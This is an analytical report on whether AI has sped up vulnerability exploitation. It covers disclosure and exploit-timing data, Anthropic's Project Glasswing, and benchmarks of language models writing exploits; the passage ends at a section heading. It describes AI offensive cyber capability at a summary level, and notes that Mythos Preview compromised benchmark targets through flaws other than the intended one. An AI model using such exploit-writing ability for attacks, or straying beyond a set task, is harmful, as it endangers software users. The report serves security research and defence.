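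Changes in the mix of flaws being counted may also affect the median. A third of the flaws VulnCheck added were in content management systems, the software that runs many websites, a larger share than in the past. Many were in plugins for WordPress, where a few security firms began issuing large numbers of CVE records in 2024. If attackers exploit flaws in website plugins at a different speed from flaws in office software, a larger share of plugin flaws will change the median.

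Rapid growth in disclosures can also lower the median delay. Suppose half of all attacks come ten days after disclosure and the other half two years after. If the number of new flaws doubles, the next half-year brings twice as many ten-day attacks but no more two-year ones, because those involve flaws disclosed before the growth. The median drops to ten days, although the delay for each kind of flaw hasn't changed. This effect was probably weak in early 2026, since the number of attacks within a month of disclosure hardly grew. It could become much stronger if attackers begin to use more of the new flaws.

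So far attackers have used few of the newly disclosed flaws. The number of CVE records rose by 45% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while additions to VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited flaws rose by 10%. New catalogue entries equalled 2.7% of new CVE records in late 2023 and 1.4% in early 2026. Garrity concludes that AI's effect has been "real but modest". VulnCheck sells information about exploited flaws, so it had no obvious commercial reason to play down the threat.

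### Google's count of exploited flaws

On 30 September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group published a more worrying analysis, *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, which covers flaws disclosed from January 2025 to August 2026. Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose by roughly two thirds, from about 10.6 to 17.6. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

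Woollacott (2026) reports in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* that exploitation grew by almost 100%. The totals for the two years show a smaller increase, so the figure probably comes from a different comparison, such as the same months of each year.

Attackers will exploit more of the 2026 flaws later, so the final count for those eight months should be higher than 141. If Google looked equally hard for exploited flaws in both years, the current data are more likely to understate the rise than to exaggerate it, which is the opposite of their effect on delays.

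Google's researchers suggest that most of the growth comes from N-days. Zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026. If these averages cover the same flaws as the totals, N-days rose from about 2.6 a month to 6.6, which accounts for about four of the seven extra flaws each month. This narrowly supports Google's description, but the split is uncertain because the published averages are rounded.

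The number of exploited flaws rose from 127 in 2025 to 141 in 2026, while the number that Google rates as high risk on its own scale rose from 28 to 75. Google's researchers say it "is possible" that attackers are using language models to study patches, advisories and proof-of-concept code, because this could be easier than finding new zero-days. The counts are consistent with that explanation, but they don't show which attackers used AI.

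Their main example is a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that an AI research agent found. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more had joined by the seventh day. Four days is an ordinary delay for a flaw that attackers want, though it is fast enough to catch many organisations unprepared. Lbath and colleagues found delays of 2 to 5 days for every year since 2022, and attackers exploited Log4Shell much faster in 2021.

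Only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026 were known to have been exploited when Google counted. VulnCheck's figure of 1.4% is higher because its catalogue includes many website plugins and its additions include old flaws. It takes years to find out how likely attackers are to eventually use a flaw, so neither figure measures that.

### The NIST study's measurements

Google counted how many flaws attackers exploit, while Lbath and colleagues measured how soon the attacks come. For each CVE record, they checked whether CISA had listed the flaw within 90 days. To avoid bias from recent flaws having had less time to be listed, they excluded records with fewer than 104 days of follow-up. The latest records they included came from mid-July 2026.

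The median time from a flaw's record to its listing by CISA was between 2 and 5 days every year. CISA listed between 24% and 30% of these flaws on or before the day of the record, again with no trend. That range is close to the share VulnCheck reports for publication-day exploitation, even though VulnCheck's catalogue is several times larger than CISA's.

This is the best evidence that the quickest attacks did not speed up. But because of the 90-day limit, Lbath and colleagues' median can't rule out a speed-up among slower attacks, which VulnCheck's data also allow. Suppose AI let attackers reach a flaw after 60 days instead of 200. The flaw would now enter the count as a slow case, which would raise the median if it changed it at all. The share of all disclosed flaws that are attacked within 90 days would be a better test, and Zero Day Clock now publishes a version of it.

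The study also uses listing dates in place of attack dates. If attackers cut their delay from two days to six hours but CISA still took several days to confirm an attack and add the flaw to its catalogue, the median might not change. The result is therefore consistent with attackers getting slightly faster, but not with the collapse shown in Zero Day Clock's original chart.

Google's results are compatible with those of Lbath and colleagues. If attackers exploit twice as many N-days but still take the usual few days to reach each one, the median time to exploitation doesn't change. Together, the two studies suggest that attackers exploited more flaws in 2026, but not clearly sooner after disclosure.

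Public exploit code did not appear faster either. For flaws that got public exploit code, the median delay after the CVE record was 5 days in 2026, compared with 1 or 2 days in every year from 2020 to 2025. People may have written exploits for more of the obscure flaws that were previously ignored, and those exploits might arrive later, so the longer delay does not necessarily mean that exploit writing slowed. Still, a general speed-up in exploit writing should have shortened the delay.

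The supply of flaws, by contrast, changed dramatically:

| Measure from Lbath and colleagues | Before | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE records, January to October | 39,638 in 2025 | 89,749 |
| Share rated critical or high | 46% in 2025 | 56% from July to October |
| Distinct finders with credit, January to October | 3,987 in 2025 | 10,326 |
| Share of credits that went to first-time finders | 51% in 2025 | 70% |
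| Severe bugs at least ten years old, per month | 2025 rate | 6 to 11 times as many from July to October |

We would expect these changes if AI mainly speeds up discovery, but they do not prove it, because less than 3% of all records name an AI system as finder. Six organisations that issue CVE records, including GitHub, Microsoft and the Linux kernel project, account for two thirds of the growth, so changes in how a few issuers work could have a large effect. The figure for old bugs also covers only a small part of all software outside the Linux kernel. But the increase occurred in every class of flaw and at about two thirds of the largest issuers, so a purely administrative explanation is unlikely.

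Vendors seem to have kept up with reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors. In a sample of 1,417 of its advisories, the yearly median time from a report to the vendor's release of a fix stayed between 96 and 119 days from 2016 to 2026. This does not include the time users take to install the fix.

Lbath and colleagues offer two possible explanations for this. Defenders may have absorbed many more flaws without falling behind, or attackers may not yet be using AI at scale or in ways that show up in catalogues. They say the records aren't enough to distinguish between the two.

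### How much of the fall AI could explain

The dates don't support crediting AI with the whole decline, as some coverage has done, including Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day*. Mandiant's mean time to exploit fell by 70 days between 2018–19 and 2025, and 58 days of that drop (83%) had occurred by 2023. Lbath and colleagues note that AI systems were not yet finding flaws in real software then. Agents that could do the work without human help came in 2025.

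| Series | Fall by 2023 | Fall after 2023 | Largest share AI could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant's mean | 58 days | 12 days | About 17% |
| Zero Day Clock's mean | 703 days | 106 days, to 2025 | About 13% |
| Zero Day Clock's median | 766 days | 5 days, to 2025 | Under 1% |

The last column is a generous estimate of AI's share, since it counts the whole fall after 2023 as caused by AI, though it counts none of the earlier fall. Half of the 12-day fall in Mandiant's figures after 2023 had happened by 2024, before agents were working alone on real software. If we count only the fall from minus 1 to minus 7 days in 2025, AI's share is at most about 9%, and a change in the number of zero-days could account for all of that fall. In Zero Day Clock's data, the missing late attacks could explain much of the fall after 2023.

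The decline in the early years looks more important when counted in days than when measured proportionally. Zero Day Clock's mean fell from 830 days to 127 between 2018 and 2023, and from 127 to 21 by 2025. Both falls were roughly sixfold, but the second took only two years. By the proportional measure, the decline appears to have sped up just as AI improved. But the figures for those later years are the least reliable, because the flaws have had the least time to attract late attacks.

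Mayoral-Vilches, who works for a company that develops AI security agents, accepts that most of the decline came before such agents were in use. He argues that defenders were already running out of time and that agents will remove whatever time is left. The older cases support his first point, since in 2021 attackers could already exploit some flaws across the internet within days of disclosure. The data up to mid-2026 don't show that agents have removed the remaining time, but tests in which models built exploits from patches within hours show that they could.

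The fall from 120 days to 80 in VulnCheck's figure happened entirely after capable agents existed, so AI could in principle explain anywhere from none to all of it. VulnCheck doesn't separate the effect of faster attackers from the effect of a different mix of flaws. The increase in exploited N-days that Google found is uncertain for the same reason.

Attackers have also become much faster at some things for reasons that have little to do with AI. The median time between one criminal group breaking into a network and handing its access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. According to Google Cloud, the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in. Mandiant's investigators did not consider breaches in 2025 to be the direct result of AI, and they still traced the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and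 organisational failures.

AI may have helped attackers even if the delay between disclosure and attack stayed flat. Attackers had more than twice as many new flaws to sort through in 2026, yet they reached the ones they wanted in the same few days as before, which might have taken longer with the tools of 2022. But they may not have needed to sort through most of the new flaws, because they could quickly rule out many by checking which products are popular and exposed to the internet.

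## Project Glasswing and AI-assisted discovery

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose language model that proved much better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic did not release it to the public because no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent its misuse. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, and wanted the makers of widely used software to fix flaws in their products before then.

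Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists twelve partners: Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Broadcom, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself. More than 40 other organisations, which Anthropic did not name, also got access. IBM announced in May that it had joined. On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October it moved the members into a wider programme for vetted security professionals.

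The model found flaws that people and automated tools had missed for years. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times. By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update with the same title as the announcement. Most of these flaws were still secret, so outsiders could not check the total. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6, a public model.

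### Why the launch works as a natural experiment

Disclosures were rising across the industry in 2026, so a before-and-after count for the Glasswing firms alone would include changes that Mythos Preview did not cause. The firms without access provide a comparison. Economists call this a natural experiment because an event outside the researcher's control changed conditions for only one group.

The partners Anthropic chose are large US firms that disclosed many flaws even before the launch. Mosk therefore compares the change in partners' disclosures with the change in non-partners', a method called difference-in-differences. If partners' monthly disclosures triple from 30 to 90 while non-partners' grow by half, from 10 to 15, the estimated effect of access is a doubling (3 ÷ 1.5). This works only if both groups' disclosures would have grown at the same rate without the launch.

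Mosk used all 176,384 CVE records published from January 2024 to October 2026 and added 720 flaws that appear only in China's national database. About 12% of the CVE records affect the Glasswing firms, which he defines as the twelve launch partners and IBM. He combined CISA's and VulnCheck's catalogues to identify the flaws attackers used.

His main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK. Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of them could join at any stage. The firms also make similar products, such as operating systems, phones and network equipment. They had other AI tools, including Chinese models, so the comparison measures what Mythos Preview added to the AI already available.

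Mosk also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel. These resemble the Glasswing firms more closely, but some may have gained access to the model in June, so he ended that comparison in May. Some may have had access even earlier. Anthropic's 40 unnamed organisations could include some of the 26, and Anthropic reported in its May update that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. If some of the comparison firms already had the model, the estimates from this group are too small.

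A change in disclosure rules could have distorted the Chinese comparison. Since 2021 Chinese vendors have had to report flaws to the government within two days, and researchers there may not publish details before a fix exists. If the government had tightened those rules in April 2026, Chinese disclosures would have fallen, making the effect of Mythos Preview look larger than it was. Mosk found no sign of this. The number of flaws that Chinese vendors published themselves rose from 46 a month to 62, and the share that independent organisations published stayed about the same. Public data cannot show whether the government withheld flaws that never reached any database.

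### More disclosures, with no sign of slower fixes

Mosk estimates that the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by a factor of about 2.2 relative to those of the Chinese firms (0.784 on a natural log scale), or roughly 36 extra flaws per firm each month. He found no effect when he ran the same calculation for a pretend launch a year earlier, and leaving out any single Glasswing firm changes the result little. Epoch AI, a research group, found a similar spike in serious flaws at 21 large organisations, though it cautions that easier discovery may not be the only cause.

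Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, so the extra flaws were not trivial. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22. It would have been long if the firms had just been publishing a backlog of old reports.

Mythos Preview's share of the rise is less certain. The estimated increase is only about 40% when measured against the non-Chinese firms. Opus 4.6, released in February, may also explain some of the difference from the Chinese firms, which could not use that model either. When Mosk allowed for a separate change starting in February, the increase he attributes to Mythos Preview fell from about 120% to about 63%. This adjustment is probably too large, because it attributes March's extra flaws to the February change, although the launch partners were already using Mythos Preview that month.

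The record of who found each flaw is another reason for caution about attributing the increase to the model. The average Glasswing firm's own staff found about 4 of its published flaws a month before the launch and 32 a month afterwards, which is the most direct evidence that the model helped. But flaws found by staff account for only about a third of the total increase. Reports by individual outside researchers, who did not have the model, tripled from about 11 a month to 33. Many of these researchers were newcomers, who may have been using public AI models.

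By contrast, established outside researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' software in 2024 reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch than researchers with no such history, and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese companies' software. Part of the drop may continue a decline that began in 2025, but Mosk suggests that these researchers moved to code where they did not have to compete with Mythos Preview. If he is right, the programme also increased the search for flaws in the software of companies that had no access to it.

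Vendors did not take longer to fix the flaws that outsiders reported through the Zero Day Initiative. Mosk's estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13% relative to other vendors. Linux distributions still took a median of one day after publication to pass fixes on to their users.

The Zero Day Initiative normally publishes its advisory once a fix is out, so the data are missing the slowest repairs of recent flaws. Comparing vendors over the same months removes some of this bias, but it would still hide an unusual delay at the Glasswing firms. Lbath and colleagues also found steady repair times, but they used advisories from the same organisation, so their result does not independently confirm the finding.

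Any backlog of unfixed flaws is more likely to be among those that nobody has disclosed yet. The partners reported finding more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms. A firm can keep fixing the flaws that outsiders report on time while the ones it finds itself pile up.

### A smaller share exploited, but the same number

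Mosk then checked whether attackers used the newly disclosed flaws. He defines a zero-day as a flaw with evidence of exploitation on or before the day its CVE record appeared, so his zero-days may include some flaws that attackers first used after an earlier advisory.

| Outcome for Glasswing firms' flaws | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Share exploited within one month | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% | Down 0.6 points from 1.6%, not significant |
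| Share exploited within three months | Down 0.8 points from 1.7%, not significant | Down 1.2 points from 1.9% |
| Share exploited as zero-days | Down 0.8 points from 1.2%, or about 70% | Down 0.9 points from 1.4%, or about 60% |
| Number exploited within three months | No estimate | No significant change |

The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited fell, but the number of exploited flaws did not clearly change. Before the launch, the Glasswing firms together disclosed about 380 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them within three months, or 1.7%. If disclosures double to 760 and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share falls to about 0.9%, even though the firms' customers face as many exploited flaws as before.

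Zero-days show the same effect most clearly. People often discover a zero-day by catching an attack in progress, whereas a flaw that a firm finds by scanning its own code usually has no known attacks. Adding hundreds of these flaws almost automatically lowers the zero-day share, even if attackers find and use as many flaws as before. If Mythos Preview had taken flaws away from attackers, the number of zero-days should have fallen, but Mosk could not detect a fall.

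Dilution may not explain the whole drop in the share. Mosk estimates that disclosures rose by two thirds or more. If the number of exploited flaws stayed constant, a rise of two thirds would cut the share by 40%, and a doubling would cut it by half. The three-month share against the non-Chinese firms fell by about two thirds. His best estimate is that the number of exploited flaws fell by about a third, which would account for the rest of the drop, but there are so few cases that this decrease could easily be chance.

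Mosk calls the fall in the share "suggestive rather than established". His Glasswing group has only 13 firms, and his comparison with Chinese firms depends on very few attacks. In the year he compared, attackers exploited eight of the Chinese firms' flaws within three months of publication, against 59 of the Glasswing firms'. The Glasswing firms' own monitoring teams also detect some of the attacks, though Mosk found the same pattern using CISA's catalogue alone.

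He says the counts rule out a doubling of attacks on the Glasswing firms. His standard errors support this for flaws exploited within two or three months, but not for those exploited within one month or for N-days. The 95% confidence interval runs from about half the earlier level to 2.6 times it for flaws exploited within one month, and from about a fifth to 2.9 times for N-days. The study therefore cannot exclude a near-tripling of N-day attacks, the kind that disclosure would be most likely to cause.

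### Whether attackers need more time

Attackers did not know about most of the flaws that AI scanning added. They could begin using those flaws only after disclosure, or after finding them independently. Mosk followed each flaw for at most three months, which is long enough to detect most attacks on the Glasswing firms' products but not most N-day attacks.

In his own earlier data, attackers exploited 221 of the flaws that the Glasswing firms published between January 2024 and March 2026. About 57% were under attack by the day of publication, and 76% within 90 days. Of the roughly 95 flaws first exploited after publication, about 53 were first exploited more than 90 days later, so the study's longest window would have missed more than half. The true proportion is probably higher, since attackers had only seven months to exploit the newest of these flaws.

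The comparison that shows no change in the number of exploited flaws also covers only flaws published through May. Microsoft disclosed an average of 178 flaws a month in April and May and 592 a month from June to September. Google's average rose from 267 to 671 over the same periods. The largest increases in disclosed flaws therefore came after that comparison ended. The Chinese comparison covers a longer period but gives only shares, not counts.

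A benefit could also appear later. Attackers had probably developed before the launch most of the zero-days they used between April and September, and defenders could not have prevented those attacks by finding the flaws in the summer. The Glasswing firms have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large fall would be hard to detect within half a year.

Attackers could gain more from better tools than from extra time. Mythos Preview wrote more working exploits in tests than the public models did, and criminals had no authorised access to it during the study. A flaw that attackers ignored in June because it was too difficult to exploit may become practical when they get a comparable model, and many organisations will still not have installed the fix.

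### Fourteen exploited flaws out of 1,061

Garrity at VulnCheck examined flaws that AI had helped to find in any company's software. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) explains that he combined his own list of Anthropic's discoveries with data from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. Of the 1,061 flaws on the combined list in July 2026, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. Garrity considers this close to the overall rate of 1.4% for the first half of the year.

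Fourteen cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If each flaw independently has the same chance of being exploited, the number exploited follows a binomial distribution. The usual exact method gives the range of chances for which 14 would not be a surprisingly high or low result.

| Flaws counted | Exploited | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted discoveries, July 2026 | 14 of 1,061 | 1.3% | 0.7% to 2.2% |
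| CVEs credited to Anthropic, July 2026 | 1 of 126 | 0.8% | 0.02% to 4.3% |
| CVEs credited to Anthropic, November 2026 | 2 of 442 | 0.45% | 0.05% to 1.6% |

AI-found flaws could thus be anywhere from about half to more than one and a half times as likely to attract attacks as flaws overall. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives the November count. Its rate of 0.45% looks much lower than 1.4%, but with only two cases, even that difference may be due to chance.

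The 1.3% and 1.4% figures also measure different things. The overall rate covers everything VulnCheck added to its catalogue, including old flaws, while the AI figure shows what share of a particular list of flaws attackers had used so far. Many of the flaws on that list were recent, so that share can only rise.

Zero-days make the comparison even harder. About 23% of the catalogue's additions were under attack by the day of publication, but the AI list probably contains few zero-days because it consists mostly of flaws that defenders and researchers reported. Excluding zero-days lowers the overall rate from 1.4% to about 1.1%, slightly below the AI rate of 1.3%. The interval is far too wide to show that AI-found flaws are riskier after disclosure, but the similarity between the original rates is not good evidence that they are equally risky.

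There is some reason to expect attackers to want flaws found with AI. Kovacs (2026) reports in SecurityWeek that Google found these flaws more likely to allow remote code execution, which means running programs on someone else's machine from a distance. Mosk found that the Glasswing firms' flaws were rated no less dangerous after the launch than before it, using a standard scoring system that predicts attacks partly from a flaw's features. The number of their flaws with public exploit code also rose by about two thirds relative to the large non-Chinese firms. The lack of extra attacks therefore can't be explained by the new flaws looking harmless.

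### From findings to published CVEs

Garrity also compared Anthropic's 23,019 reported findings with the 126 CVE records he could trace to them by July. Those findings came from Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects and exclude the 10,000 serious flaws that its partners found, many of them in private code. The low CVE count therefore does not mean that the whole programme achieved little.

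Most of the 23,019 were unconfirmed "candidates", which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone checked it. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the later stages as of May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| Stage of the open-source scan | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
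|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Public identifiers | 88 of the patched flaws had one | 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories |

The number of findings falls most before maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects, hear about them. By November, outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the candidates and confirmed 6,009 of those as real. Anthropic and the firms had sent only 1,862 of the reviewed findings to maintainers. Anthropic says limited capacity was holding back reports of confirmed flaws. It sent another 3,225 findings directly to maintainers without outside review, sometimes because they had asked for them.

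The review's 94.2% success rate may not hold for all the candidates, since the firms had checked only 17% of them and started with those that looked most serious. The flaws counted as "real" also include some that others had already reported and some that maintainers did not think worth fixing. As of May, reviewers had confirmed 90.6% of the findings that Claude rated as serious, but agreed with that rating in only 62.4% of cases. VulnCheck says the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner as not being vulnerabilities.

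The number of CVEs is an undercount of useful discoveries. Maintainers may need weeks to write a fix after receiving a report, and many findings were still under a 90-day embargo when Garrity counted them in July. Maintainers may also publish a GitHub advisory instead of a CVE record, or fix the flaw without announcing it.

VulnCheck's November article gives a lower figure of 217 findings marked as fixed. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported 202 in September, so the count rose by only 15 while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two companies' figures, notes that 217 counts only the findings with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. The dashboard's total of 629 also includes patches from maintainers who never replied to the report. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data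 and Anthropic sells the model, so each has a reason to prefer its own reading. By either count, maintainers had fixed fewer than 2% of the candidates.

Confirmed flaws that nobody has fixed may matter more to attackers than those with CVE records. Criminals learn nothing from them while they stay secret, but the software remains vulnerable, and other people may find the same flaws. VulnCheck counted about 1,650 findings marked as duplicates by November, up from 2 in September. In an earlier look at Anthropic's ledger, VulnCheck described an OpenSSL flaw that another group, AISLE, had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. These cases involve researchers rather than criminals, but they show that more than one party may know about a finding waiting in a queue.

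### The BeyondTrust flaw

The clearest case of attackers using an AI-assisted discovery is CVE-2026-1731, the BeyondTrust flaw that one group exploited within four days of disclosure and five more groups within seven. An autonomous research agent from Hacktron AI found the flaw, which was disclosed in early 2026, before Glasswing began. According to Greig (2026), in the article *Google* for the news site The Record, the attackers gained greater control of the systems they had entered, stole data and installed further malware, including programs that mine cryptocurrency.

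BeyondTrust's software gives staff and suppliers remote access to company systems, which makes it a valuable target. The attackers would probably have moved just as quickly if a person had found and disclosed the same flaw. But without the agent, the flaw might have stayed hidden for longer. Organisations that patched within four days benefited from the discovery, because they fixed a flaw that an attacker might otherwise have found first. Some of those that patched late suffered attacks that might not have happened that month if the flaw had stayed hidden.

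The case also shows that an exploitation rate doesn't measure how much damage each flaw causes. Garrity's 14 exploited flaws include one in a BeyondTrust product. Each flaw adds one to that total, whether six groups use it to break into companies or someone tries it against a single decoy server. If AI scanning finds a few more flaws that several groups use to break into companies, the damage could rise a great deal while the rate barely changes.

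### Whether faster discovery has fed attackers

AI has shortened the path from vulnerability discovery to commodity attack tools in individual cases, but there is no good evidence that it has done so on a large scale. The Glasswing firms disclosed far more flaws, yet the number that attackers exploited within three months did not detectably rise. Attackers had used only 14 of the AI-assisted discoveries on Garrity's list by July. If they had quickly exploited many of the new flaws, both counts would probably have been higher.

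Both could have missed a slower or smaller increase. Google's monthly averages suggest that exploited N-days across the industry rose about two and a half times between 2025 and 2026, and Mosk's wide interval for the Glasswing firms includes a rise of that size. Neither source shows how many of those N-days came from AI-assisted discoveries. If attackers keep their earlier pace, more than half of the N-day attacks on the flaws disclosed from June to September will start over three months after publication, so catalogue data from 2027 will be a much better test.

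## Experiments in writing exploits with AI

Laboratory tests come closer than Mosk's counts to showing what criminals would do with a model as strong as Mythos Preview. Researchers give a model a flaw, a copy of the vulnerable software and a limit on time or money, then check whether it produces a working exploit.

The results depend heavily on what the model starts with, since a description of the flaw, the vendor's fix and an input that crashes the program each remove part of the work. They also depend on what counts as success, which ranges from crashing a program to taking over the machine.

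### GPT-4 in April 2024

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, tested ten language models on 15 disclosed flaws in open-source software, such as website plugins and Python packages. They gave each model a description of each flaw and a vulnerable copy of the software, then checked by hand whether its attacks worked. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%), and the other nine models exploited none.

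A flaw counts toward the 87% if any of five attempts to exploit it succeeded. Single attempts succeeded 40% of the time and cost $3.52 each, so a working exploit cost about $8.80 on average. Fang and colleagues estimated that a human expert would need half an hour per flaw, which would cost $25 at $50 an hour. If half an hour is realistic, these flaws were easy to exploit compared with those in Ablon and Bogart's study, where specialists took a median of 22 calendar days per exploit.

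Without the descriptions, GPT-4 correctly identified five of the 15 flaws but exploited only one. An attacker using GPT-4 in 2024 therefore still depended on someone else to find and describe the flaw.

Fifteen flaws are too few to estimate either rate precisely. The exact 95% confidence interval is about 60% to 98% with the descriptions and 0.2% to 32% without them. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two rates, but neither applies to software in general, especially because the researchers kept only flaws they could reproduce.

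A more serious objection is that GPT-4 may have copied some of its attacks, since the agent could search the web and people often publish exploit code within days of disclosure. Fang and colleagues point out that 11 of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and that it still exploited nine of them. GPT-4 couldn't have memorized exploits for those nine, but the agent could still have found them online.

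Whether an agent writes a new exploit or reuses a public one may not matter much to an unskilled attacker, because an agent that finds, repairs and runs other people's code is already doing some of the packaging. But it matters a great deal for the roughly 96% of flaws for which Householder and colleagues found no public exploit, because an agent would have nothing to copy.

### Web flaws in October 2025

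*A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test with a lower standard for success. The researchers asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1, for proofs of concept for 100 web application flaws dating from 2017 to 2024. They spent more than 600 hours rebuilding the vulnerable applications and another 121 hours checking whether the models' code worked.

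| What the models received | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| The description | 8% | 8% |
| The description and the patch | 13% | 20% |
| The description, the patch and the files it changed | 21% | 34% |
| Extra context, down to the relevant functions | 38% | 54% |
| Extra context, worked examples and feedback on attempts | 68% | 72% |

The 8% and GPT-4's 87% eighteen months earlier come from different tasks. GPT-4 could explore running software and search the web, while these models at first had to write their code from documents alone. Zhao and colleagues traced 86.4% of the early failures to missing information about how the application was laid out, so the models often had information about the flaw but couldn't work out how to reach it.

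An attacker can usually get that information for open-source software, but in this study the researchers collected it, so part of the rise to 72% reflects human help. The last row also changes several things at once, so it does not show how much the feedback contributed.

Some of the models' output was new. The US National Vulnerability Database accepted 14 of the proofs of concept, and the public archive Exploit DB accepted nine. If more people use models this way, public code should start to appear for flaws that human exploit writers ignored. A proof of concept for a web flaw is often close to a usable attack, but it may still need work before it is useful to a criminal.

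### ExploitBench and the models of 2026

Security researcher Sean Heelan tested AI models on harder software. He asked GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 to write working exploits for a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code, and varied the protections around it. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.2 shows how AI can generate real-world cyber exploits*, GPT-5.2 completed every task, Opus 4.5 failed two, and together they wrote more than 40 exploits. Because the flaw was new, the models had no public exploit to copy. But every exploit used that one flaw, so the results don't give a success rate for flaws in general.

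In April 2026 Anthropic reported that engineers with no formal security training had asked Mythos Preview to find and exploit a flaw overnight, and had a complete exploit by morning. Anthropic did not report how many such attempts failed. Only a month earlier, its researchers had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

ExploitBench, a test by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, measures this change. It uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the score covers 16 separate achievements, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses inside V8. A model could therefore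 score 50% by reaching half of the achievements without completing an exploit.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models independently of their developers, ran its own version of the benchmark for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The Decoder reported the scores from the benchmark's developers. OpenAI published a third set of scores with its model GPT-5.6, and *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity*, from the security company Penligent, reproduces them.

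| Model | CAISI | Benchmark's developers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | | | 78% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 62% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 34% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | | |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 21.4% | | |

Mythos Preview's score varies by 17 points depending on who ran the test, a gap as large as its lead over GPT-5.5 in CAISI's results. Scores are therefore comparable only within a column. GPT-5.6 Sol roughly matched Mythos Preview in OpenAI's test, but its 73.5% is not comparable with CAISI's 57.2%.

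The models differ more clearly in how often they complete an exploit. In the developers' test, Mythos Preview gained full control of V8 in at least one attempt for 21 of the 41 flaws. GPT-5.5 did so for two flaws, and no other model did so for any. In July the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was about to become open-weight. It scored 32% but completed no exploits, while the most capable models completed 20 on average (UK AISI / CAISI (2026)).

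ExploitGym, a broader benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley and other institutions, covers 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and many open-source programs. The model gets a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to get its own code running on the target. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks (17%), compared with 15 tasks for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview broke into another 69 targets through a flaw other than the intended one. These don't count as successes in the benchmark, but they would be just as useful to an attacker. The main security defences were switched off, so the success rate against normally protected software would probably be lower.

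### From a public fix to an exploit

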